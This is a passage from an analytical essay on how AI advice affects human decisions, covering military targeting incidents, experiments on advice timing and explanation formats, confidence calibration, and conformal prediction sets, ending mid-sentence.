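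One reason may be cost, since a team's decision counts as one observation however many people are on the team. If Lamparth and colleagues had given AI advice to half of their 48 teams, they could have reliably detected an increase from 20% to about 60% in the share of teams that recommended firing. They would probably have missed an increase from 20% to 35%, which would matter greatly in a real crisis.

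Researchers could learn more from each team by including smaller questions with known answers. Players might have to judge whether a radar signal comes from a warship or a decoy, or which ships could reach the strait within six hours. Researchers would plant errors in some of the AI's answers. They could then calculate players' uptake of good and bad advice, even if experts disagreed about the overall strategy. They could also pause the game to test players' situational awareness.

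### Mistakes in real operations

In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct reading and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion, though they note that the crew were under extreme stress. The system was conventional automation rather than modern AI. Investigators of real incidents also rarely know what the same people would have done without the system.

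Overload could also explain the case, since O'Connor writes that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Evidence that the system was reliable might have persuaded a sailor who read "civilian" and didn't believe it, but one too busy to take in the label needed fewer things to attend to.

Horowitz and Kahn describe accidents in which people relied too much on automation. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely. If an organisation orders a crew to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the mistake is the organisation's, and testing individual operators for automation bias may not reveal it.

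The most recent case is the strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. According to O'Connor, it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. By late November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation, so accounts of the cause are based on what officials and other sources have told reporters.

In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. They said the site had probably been on a target list the US military had built over decades, whereas AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets. Staff who noticed an anomaly could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, but it was unclear whether anyone had. Albergotti argues that an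 AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. This argument is about what an AI could have done if asked to check, and it doesn't establish what part Maven played.

Later reports gave AI a larger role. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) says a Pentagon investigation found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting both contributed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the *Los Angeles Times*, emphasises a missed note and computer systems that did not communicate with each other.

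凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, explains how these failures may have combined. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

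These accounts are partly compatible. Some people may have left the wrong label in the database, and others may then have missed it because they expected Maven to catch it. If so, the staff made an error of omission by treating the lack of a warning as evidence that the record was up to date.

A missing warning is informative only if the system would have given one when something was wrong. Suppose that 2% of the entries on a target list are out of date. If a system flags 90% of those and raises no false alarms, an entry without a flag has only a 0.2% chance of being out of date. If the system doesn't check for outdated entries at all, the chance is still 2%. On a list of 1,000 targets, the first system would miss about two outdated entries and the second would miss all 20, but an unflagged entry looks the same to the officer in both cases.

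None of this shows that Maven caused harm in the sense used here. The school might have been hit without Maven, because the wrong label was years old and human reviewers had already missed the error. But without Maven, the staff might have checked the site themselves, or struck fewer targets that day and never reached the school. It isn't clear from the public reports which is more likely.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies current military tasks. He also said that militaries can't know whether their AI tools help unless they assess the results. Central Command could do part of this assessment in an exercise. It could add outdated entries to a target list, give the list to some staff with Maven and to others without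 it, and count how many of the planted errors each group catches in the same amount of time.

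## What to show the decision maker, and when

A hospital that has measured how a program affects its doctors can still change that effect by changing how they use the program. It could leave some scans to the doctor alone, let the program decide others, and show the program's advice only on the rest. When it shows advice, it has to choose whether the doctor answers before seeing it, and whether to add reasons, evidence or alternatives.

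### Which cases to advise on

There are far too many possible arrangements to test them all. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, describe a shortcut for yes-or-no questions. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the study of 227 radiologists described earlier.) The AI has to give a calibrated probability for each case. Researchers show people that probability on every case in a trial and record how often they are right at each value. If *x* is the AI's probability of "yes", then *V*(*x*) is people's accuracy after seeing it. The AI alone would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. It should therefore decide alone wherever

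*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

and people should decide the rest. Economists call *V* a sufficient statistic, because a designer who knows it doesn't also need to know why people use the advice well or badly.

Suppose the program gives 100 scans a 95% chance of cancer. If it decided alone, it would classify them all as cancer and be right on 95. If the doctor sees the advice, catches two of the five false alarms and wrongly dismisses six real cancers, she is right on only 91. A perfectly rational doctor would not score below 95 on average, because she would overrule the program only when her own evidence was strong enough to justify it. Automating these scans therefore improves accuracy only if doctors make mistakes in using the advice.

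Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they earned more for accurate answers. They also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, which it made without web access. The people were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but they did well on different statements. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI.

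In September 2024, new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five arrangements. The times below are averages over all statements, and those the AI decided count as zero.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | People's time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People see the AI's probability on everything | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People see one of three broad levels on everything | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
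| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people see its probability on the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

People did better with AI advice on every statement than they did unaided, but slightly worse than the AI alone. Letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about added 2.6 points and saved more than half of people's time. Almost all of that gain came from dividing the work. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

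People lost accuracy on the confident cases mainly because they trusted their own research too much. Of the statements they called definitely false in the first stage, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's slight neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. The radiologists instead underweighted the program, which Agarwal and colleagues suggest may be because professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. Either error can make automation worthwhile, but the thresholds of 33% and 69% are specific to these participants and statements.

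A hospital would have to estimate its own thresholds, which takes less data if it uses a few broad bands of probability. If doctors are right about 80% of the time in a band, the hospital needs around 250 independent readings in that band to measure their accuracy to within five percentage points.

Automation is also riskier in medicine than in this experiment. A prediction with 95% confidence is wrong one time in twenty, and no doctor sees those mistakes before they reach the patient. If a new scanner spoils the calibration, so that "95%" now means 80%, accuracy on those scans falls by 15 percentage points without anyone noticing. Having doctors read a random sample of the automated scans would reveal the problem. The method can give more weight to some errors than others, but the hospital has to choose the weights.

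Giving people AI advice on every statement looks worse when the AI is stronger. The August 2026 version of the paper estimates the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access. The AI alone would be right 86.4% of the time, while people who received its advice on every statement would be right 83.0% of the time. The best division of work between people and the AI would have people decide 13.9% of the statements and reach 86.7% accuracy, barely more than the AI alone. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

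### When to withhold the advice

If a person must make every decision, the hospital can still choose when to show the AI's advice. It could also make the advice vaguer to encourage people to think harder, but this would have lowered accuracy in the fact-checking experiment. People did spend about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. But according to the first-stage estimates, they were right 64% of the time when they saw a probability of 57%, and 79% of the time when they saw 81%, an average of 71.5%. If the AI had shown "69%" for every statement in an equal mix of these two groups, people would have been right only about 69% of the time.

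This calculation assumes that people respond only to the stated probability, regardless of its wording or the mix of cases behind it. The assumption worked well enough in fact-checking, where the predictions for all five arrangements came within 1.6 points of the results. It is less safe in radiology, because it can fail when the person's evidence overlaps heavily with the AI's, and a doctor and a program usually look at the same image. Agarwal and colleagues also cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which people did better overall with less precise AI advice, because they put in much less effort when the advice was more precise.

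Another option is to show only confident predictions. The fact-checkers would have lost little, since the AI's uncertain predictions barely helped them, and it might have helped the radiologists, whose diagnoses got worse when they saw uncertain ones. The doctor would also have fewer messages to attend to. But she might think a blank screen means the AI found nothing wrong, as some mammogram readers may have done when CAD marked nothing. In the fact-checking experiment, people who got no individual prediction still knew what share of such statements was true. A hospital could likewise display "no reliable prediction" instead of leaving the space empty.

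### Before or after the person commits

Commit-first is one of several designs that psychologists call cognitive forcing, which make people stop and think before accepting an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 online participants. Each participant looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, offered suggestions with an explanation. The forcing designs made participants answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. Under the ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared at once.

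In cases where the AI was wrong, participants without AI found the right ingredient to replace 49% of the time. Those who saw the wrong advice immediately found it 8% of the time, and those with a forcing design found it 27% of the time. The forcing designs therefore recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer commit-first to a delay.

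But forcing did not improve overall accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without it. People also seem to have used correct advice less with forcing. They found the right ingredient about 72% of the time when correct advice appeared at once and 67% of the time with forcing, according to rough estimates from the published averages. On these figures, forcing raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases.

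The evidence that forcing designs take more effort and are liked less is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Participants rated these designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64, but did not find the task harder. They liked and trusted the designs slightly less, though that difference could be due to chance. The evidence for a trade-off is mainly correlational. People did better on wrong advice when they rated the task as harder and liked and trusted the system less. The added time is more certain. A doctor with forty scans to read before noon would lose 20 minutes to a 30-second delay on each.

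Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. This is true of the full answer, which required choosing both the ingredient to remove and its best replacement. But when the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups about equally in finding the ingredient to remove. Success rates rose from 8% to 29% among those high in the trait and from 9% to 26% among the rest.

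Later tests have had mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments in which people searched for the shortest path through a network or corrected errors in a text. Giving them only part of an explanation made them less likely to follow wrong suggestions. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can add to people's mental load and lower their performance.

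*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of clinicians, gives a reason to show advice early. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave its opinion after theirs, and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians who kept their own answers were more likely to lower their scores than raise them.

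*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared the two orders among 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians diagnosing skin conditions from photographs. Final answers were about equally accurate in both orders, but people who saw the AI's advice first could no longer see it when they gave their final answer.

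Showing the AI's advice first seemed to make people more deferential. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 points higher in the group that saw the advice first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* overstates this result when it presents it as evidence that physicians catch AI errors only if they think for themselves first. Participants counted as deferential if they were never right on an image the AI got wrong, and each physician saw only two or three such images. Without AI, physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. A physician at that level who ignored the AI completely would have about a 78% chance of getting two such images wrong and being labelled deferential. Each group also had only about 19 physicians, so 19 points is about four people.

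Most of these results make sense if commit-first lowers uptake of both good and bad advice. Suppose it reduces the doctor's *r* from 0.5 to 0.4 and her *m* from 0.3 to 0.2. Her accuracy with advice then falls by 4.7 points on the very hard cases discussed earlier, where the AI is far more accurate than she is, and rises by 0.3 points on the routine cases, where she is slightly more accurate than the AI. Commit-first is most useful where the doctor is at least as good as the AI. It also keeps her in practice and lets the hospital keep track of *r* and *m*, which may justify using it on a sample of cases even where it lowers her accuracy.

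### What to attach to the advice

Xu and colleagues also varied what they showed people alongside the AI's prediction. The laypeople judged whether moles were melanomas or harmless, and the AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 images. Some saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same label, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how much the laypeople's accuracy changed, in percentage points.

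| Added to the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also hurt most when it was wrong. They seem to have made laypeople follow the AI more without helping them judge when they should. In one case the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the language model supported the mistake by pointing out that the mole's two halves didn't match. A layperson could see the mismatch but had no way of knowing that harmless moles can look like this too.

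Even so, written explanations gave the highest average accuracy, although the overall differences between formats were not statistically significant. Based on the figures in the table, written explanations beat the bare prediction at any error rate low enough for the advice to be worth showing. At the study's error rate, the bare prediction is better only if the mistakes caused by wrong advice are about four times as harmful as those that right advice prevents.

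The physicians had the harder task of naming the condition in a photograph without a list of options. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with written explanations. The difference of 8.1 points could be due to chance (p = 0.268), so the study does not establish that physicians do best without explanations. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians were also resilient to wrong advice. But they were so rarely right without AI that wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. The comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did, is better evidence that expertise protects people.

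Radiologists seemed to benefit from explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a short answer with little or no reasoning, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

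Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group, 7.2 points more often than those who saw the short answer, and 9.7 points more often than those who saw the list. But each format came from a different prompt, and the prompts also changed GPT-4's accuracy. Its diagnosis was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with the short answer, and its first choice on the list was right in 65%. If radiologists are right 90% of the time with right advice and 30% of the time with wrong advice, the 5-point gap in GPT-4's accuracy between step-by-step reasoning and the short answer would raise radiologists' accuracy by three points. That could explain almost half of the 7.2-point advantage.

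Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this with a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI was right, and step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead. They also ran a comparison limited to cases in which the AI was consistently right or consistently wrong across all formats. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. Judging from the percentages, only about eight of the 20 cases qualified, so this comparison could easily have missed a real benefit.

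### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Expertise may explain why written reasoning seemed to help the radiologists but not the primary care physicians. The radiologists were working in their own field, whereas the physicians were not dermatologists. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, describes a study in which explanations of uncertain AI advice helped experts but not others. But in the radiology experiment, both generalists and specialists tended to do best with step-by-step reasoning, so greater expertise was not clearly needed.

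Another possibility is that the radiologists could check the reasoning more easily. A typical explanation cited facts from the case description, such as a patient's blind eye and the masses in her liver, and a radiologist could compare each with the text. In contrast, a layperson lacks the skill to judge whether a mole's border is irregular enough to matter. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

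The radiologists' behaviour doesn't fit this account well. They followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the time with the short answer. If the reasoning had helped them find the AI's mistakes, they should have followed wrong advice clearly less often when they saw it. It also didn't matter much whether the explanation was correct. When the AI's diagnosis was right, they followed it 94.0% of the time with flawed step-by-step reasoning and 90.8% with sound reasoning. The reasoning may only have made them more willing to accept right answers, as it did with the laypeople in the dermatology study.

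The AI's overall error rate can't explain much either, because it was right about 79% of the time for the primary care physicians and 75–80% of the time for the radiologists in the two groups that matter here. The difference between those two radiology groups is more important, because the format of the advice affected how often the AI was right. That couldn't happen in the dermatology study, where a separate model made the prediction before any explanation was added. GPT-4's extra right answer may have been worth three points, and once those are subtracted, chance could explain the remaining disagreement between the two studies. Written reasoning may do little for doctors' accuracy on average, or it may help in some tasks and hurt in others. To find out, researchers could give doctors identical diagnoses, some right and some wrong, and randomly attach nothing, a fluent argument, or a few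 facts that they can check in seconds.

Radiologists given a list of possible diagnoses followed its first choice 63–80% of the time when it was wrong, even though such lists are meant to stop doctors from settling on one diagnosis too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop searching for a sixth. The lists' wrong first choices may also have been more plausible than the errors in other formats, since the errors did not all occur in the same cases. Zewe reports a different use of alternatives, in which the doctor gives her own hypothesis and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. This might widen her search, but the dermatology study did not test it.

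Until there is better evidence, a sensible default for doctors is a short answer that points to something they can check, such as a spot on the image or a line in the file, with longer reasoning on request. In a study cited in the review, advice phrased as an instruction won more agreement than advice phrased as a finding, so "irregular nodule, upper lobe" may leave more room for judgment than "order a biopsy". Extra detail should be included only if it has been shown to improve decisions, because it can win approval without improving them, as it did in the Israeli targeting experiments. Letting people choose the format, as some of Hood's analysts could, is easy, but the evidence for it is weak.

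| Choice | What it protects against | What it costs | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides the cases where it is confident | People wrongly overruling it; wasted effort | Nobody catches its confident mistakes | Strong for laypeople checking facts; not a test of medical use |
| Show only confident advice | Being misled by uncertain advice; overload | A blank screen may look like an all-clear | Indirect |
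| Show advice at once | Keeping a wrong answer when the AI has the right one | More anchoring on wrong advice | Moderate where the AI is the stronger partner |
| Commit-first | Anchoring on wrong advice | Time, and some good advice | Mixed; less wrong advice followed, but no consistent gain in accuracy |
| Delay the advice or give it on request | Accepting advice without thinking | Time, and possibly some good advice | One experiment with laypeople |
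| Written reasoning | Rejecting right advice | Reading time; laypeople also follow more wrong advice | Fairly good for laypeople, conflicting for doctors |
| Facts the person can check quickly | Following wrong advice | Work to prepare; can't reveal what the AI left out | Several experiments, but little direct evidence from doctors |
| List of alternatives | Settling on one answer too soon | More reading; the list may look complete | Weak, and the one direct comparison was unfavourable |

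## How the advisor should express confidence

A program can express its confidence as a percentage, in words, as a list of possible answers, or by declining to answer. None of these formats helps much unless the confidence is informative.

### Calibration and discrimination

To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bands of similar confidence, such as 80–90%, and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right:

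expected calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share right|

A perfectly calibrated program scores 0. The Brier score, used earlier for forecasts, also works for confidence in an answer:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − result)²

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are again better. Unlike the calibration error, the Brier score also improves with better discrimination. The usual measure of discrimination alone is the area under the curve, as with the sepsis scores. Here it is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is again no better than chance.

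Calibration without discrimination is of little use to the doctor. Suppose a hospital can choose between two programs that name one of several possible diagnoses, and each is right on 80% of scans. The constant program always shows 80%. The varying program shows 95% on 70% of scans and 45% on the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated. The doctor is right 70% of the time on every kind of scan. With the constant program, the best she can do is follow it every time and be right on 80%. With the varying program, she can follow it when it shows 95% and rely on herself otherwise:

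0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 70% = 87.5%

She now does better than she or the program would alone, although the varying program is no more accurate than the constant one.

The table also includes two miscalibrated versions of the varying program. Its results are for a doctor who takes the displayed confidence at face value and follows the program whenever that figure is above her own 70%.

| Program | Confidence shown | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Area under the curve | Doctor's accuracy |
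|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 80% |
| Varying | 95% or 45% | 0 | 0.108 | 0.83 | 87.5% |
| Varying, overconfident | 99% or 80% | 0.133 | 0.145 | 0.83 | 80% |
| Varying, underconfident | 65% or 30% | 0.255 | 0.177 | 0.83 | 70% |

The overconfident version leads her to follow it every time, and the underconfident version leads her to ignore it. Both still rank their answers as well as the original does, so a hospital with enough past cases could correct the displayed figures. It couldn't do the same for the constant program, because that program gives no sign of which answers are weak. A buyer should worry more about poor discrimination than about poor calibration, provided that someone will recalibrate the figures.

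The doctor's gain also depends on her own accuracy. All 7.5 points come from the scans on which the program is right 45% of the time and she is right 70% of the time. If she were right on only 40% of those scans, she would do best to follow the program on every scan, and its better discrimination would not improve her accuracy. She could still use it to decide when to order another test.

### From the model's confidence to the reader's

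Advice from a language model involves three distinct levels of confidence: the internal probability the model assigns to its answer, the certainty its words convey, and how likely the reader thinks the answer is to be right. For example, a model might assign cancer a probability of 55% and write "the findings are consistent with malignancy", which the doctor might take to mean 90%.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the gap between a language model's confidence in its answers and people's confidence in them. They showed 301 online participants questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. For multiple-choice questions, they took the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options. For short-answer questions,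 they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an area under the curve between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60 on the same measure, so most of the useful information never reached them. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Part of this overestimate may come from how Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions. They sampled across the range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of the selected questions correctly, so a participant who expected a model's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The sampling can't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

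In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", whatever their internal confidence. Participants' confidence rose and fell with the wording. It is reassuring that people understood the words, but a model can also make a wrong answer more believable just by opening with "I am sure". Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, so they had little knowledge to check the wording against.

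Longer explanations also made participants more confident in an answer but no better at judging whether it was correct. Each participant saw answers in several lengths. Some came with only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", typically nine words long, and others with a short explanation of roughly 24 to 34 words or a long one of roughly 64 to 115. The area under the curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference that chance could explain. This is another reason for the short default recommended above.

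Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings in which it already did. In those ratings, participants' judgments of the model's answers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation based on real ratings, since nobody had used a model with matched wording. Matching the wording didn't make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Like the doctor who finds the program's uncertain scans even harder than the program does, participants did worse than the model when they departed from its answer, getting 33% of those questions right while the model got 39%.

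There is less evidence on how an advisor's overconfidence affects decisions. Schoenegger and colleagues instructed their poor forecasting assistant to be overconfident but also gave it a second bad instruction, so their results can't isolate the effect of overconfidence. A clean test would give people identical answers and vary only the stated confidence. It would also have to run long enough for people to notice that answers given with 95% confidence were wrong too often. West Point cadets switched more readily for sources described as well tested, so people do respond to claims about reliability, but that doesn't show how quickly they would discount a false claim.

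Until such tests exist, a number is safer than words alone. "Likely" covers 60% to 90% on NATO's scale, and our doctor should follow a program at 80% but overrule it at 65%, so the word is too vague to guide that choice. The number should preferably come from the model's internal probabilities, corrected against past cases. Earlier work cited by Steyvers and colleagues found that asking a model to state its confidence was less accurate than reading those probabilities.

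### Confidence that fits the person's own

Even a well-calibrated number can mislead someone who combines it with her own judgment. Suppose the doctor and the program each estimate the probability of cancer for 400 patients, and both give only 40% or 60% as answers. The table shows how many patients in each group of 100 have cancer.

| | Program shows 40% | Program shows 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor thinks 40% | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
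| Doctor thinks 60% | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The doctor and the program are both perfectly calibrated. For example, 120 of the 200 patients for whom the program shows 60% have cancer. But when both estimates are 60%, only 40% of patients have it. This could happen if a certain kind of old scar raises both estimates. A doctor who treats a higher estimate from either as a stronger reason to diagnose cancer can get at most 300 of the 400 patients right. Someone who had seen the table would diagnose cancer only when the two estimates differed, and would get 320 right.

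To rule this out, *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proposes that the true chance of the outcome must not fall when the person's confidence and the AI's confidence both rise or stay the same. The maximum alignment error is the size of the largest violation. In the table it is 40 percentage points, because the chance of cancer drops from 80% to 40% when one of the two confidence figures rises.

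One remedy is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the program separately for each level of the doctor's confidence. When the doctor is 60% confident, the program would show 80% in place of its original 40%, and 40% in place of its original 60%. She could then simply act on the displayed figure. The program has to know her confidence first, so this works only with commit-first. The hospital also needs enough past cases at each level of her confidence.

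In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the idea on 703 people with a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, and said how confident they were. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could revise their guess. They gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer.

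Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI but saw cards selected in different ways. In the worst-aligned group, participants saw disproportionately many black cards when the pile held more red cards than the AI's figure implied, and disproportionately many red cards when it held fewer. Their own evidence therefore pointed them in the wrong direction when the AI's figure needed correcting. The maximum alignment error was 20 points in this group and 10 and 6 points in the other two.

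When participants' first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. A fourth group saw the same misleading selection of cards as the worst-aligned group, but with multicalibrated AI figures. Multicalibration cut the alignment error from 20 points to 12, but participants made the best final guess only about two points more often, whether their first guess had been good or bad.

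The two-point gain is more relevant to a hospital than the 15-point difference, which came from changing the evidence people saw. A hospital can change what the program displays, but it can't choose which features of a scan will mislead its doctors. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect larger gains from finer bands or more data, which is plausible but untested here.

Alignment could also make it easier to learn when to trust a program. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) compares a learner's decisions over many cases with the best possible ones. Suppose the doctor has four levels of confidence and the program has 100. Without alignment, each of the 400 combinations can mean something different, so she may have to learn them one by one. With perfect alignment, she only has to learn four thresholds, one for each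 level of her own confidence, and should diagnose cancer when the program's confidence is above the threshold.

These results assume that she eventually learns the truth about every case, but many doctors and most intelligence analysts don't. Also, the learners in the paper's tests were algorithms running on data from earlier experiments, so the tests don't show that people would learn faster.

She still has to learn the thresholds. In the earlier example of eleven patients, the doctor's and the program's confidence were perfectly aligned, but following whichever was more confident misdiagnosed two patients. The right rule was to diagnose cancer only if at least one of them was certain.

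### Showing a set of possible answers

An advisor can also express uncertainty by showing a prediction set, which is a list of answers built to contain the right one at least a chosen share of the time, say 90%. The usual method for building the list, conformal prediction, works with almost any model that scores the possible answers.

Suppose the hospital has 99 old scans with known diagnoses. For each scan, it records the probability that the program gave to the correct diagnosis, then ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest. If the 90th is 12%, the program will list every diagnosis to which it gives at least 12%. If it gives cancer 93% on a new scan, it lists only cancer. If it gives scar 45%, cancer 35% and tuberculosis 15%, it lists all three. The doctor can therefore judge how uncertain the program is from the length of the list, unlike with the lists of five that the radiologists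 saw in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment.

The 90% guarantee holds only if new scans resemble the old ones, and only on average. If one case in six is unusual, the sets could contain the right diagnosis for 96% of common cases and 60% of unusual ones and still reach 90% overall.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports a trial in which 2,751 online participants sorted photographs into 16 categories, such as animals and vehicles. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the image classifier 84.8%. In the strict version of the system, participants had to choose from the set of categories it suggested. In the lenient version, they could also pick "Other" and name a category outside that set.

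The strict version consistently gave better results, even though it guarantees a mistake whenever the set leaves out the right answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) offers a partial explanation. In the lenient version, people found the right answer outside the set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. Some of those wrong answers might also have occurred in the strict version, since people can still choose a wrong answer from the set.

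The result doesn't justify forcing doctors to choose from a list, because the participants were laypeople who were less accurate than the classifier, and nobody was hurt when a set was wrong. Under the strict version, people must also choose very accurately to beat the classifier, which is right 84.8% of the time. If 95% of sets contain the right answer, people must pick it from those sets more than 89% of the time. If only 90% do, they must pick it more than 94% of the time. Larger sets leave out the right answer less often but are harder to choose from, and in the trial people were more accurate with smaller sets unless the images were very easy.

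Some of the benefit could come from seeing any shortlist. To separate this from the benefit of varying the list's length, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) compared people who had no help, people who saw a fixed number of top answers, and people who saw conformal sets, whose length varies. Both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) compared four displays among 600 people and measured how much they would pay for the advice. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) cites both among studies showing that prediction sets help people, but notes that the method has had less impact in practice, and suggests this is because a prediction is rarely the end goal.

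A doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy needs to know how likely cancer is, but a prediction set shows only which diagnoses are possible. A program can produce the same set, {scar, cancer}, for two scans even if it gives cancer a probability of 80% on one and 15% on the other. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes the more general point that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is underdefined. Showing the probability next to each diagnosis would give the doctor the information she needs, if the probabilities are calibrated.

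Sets can also contain implausible answers. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets for images of cervical cells with labels from several experts. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. A doctor who often has to rule out unlikely diagnoses may soon stop reading the sets.

### Declining to answer

The simplest way to express very low confidence is to give no answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how readily language models do this with a test called AA-Omniscience. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private questions, which models answer in their own words without tools such as web search. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

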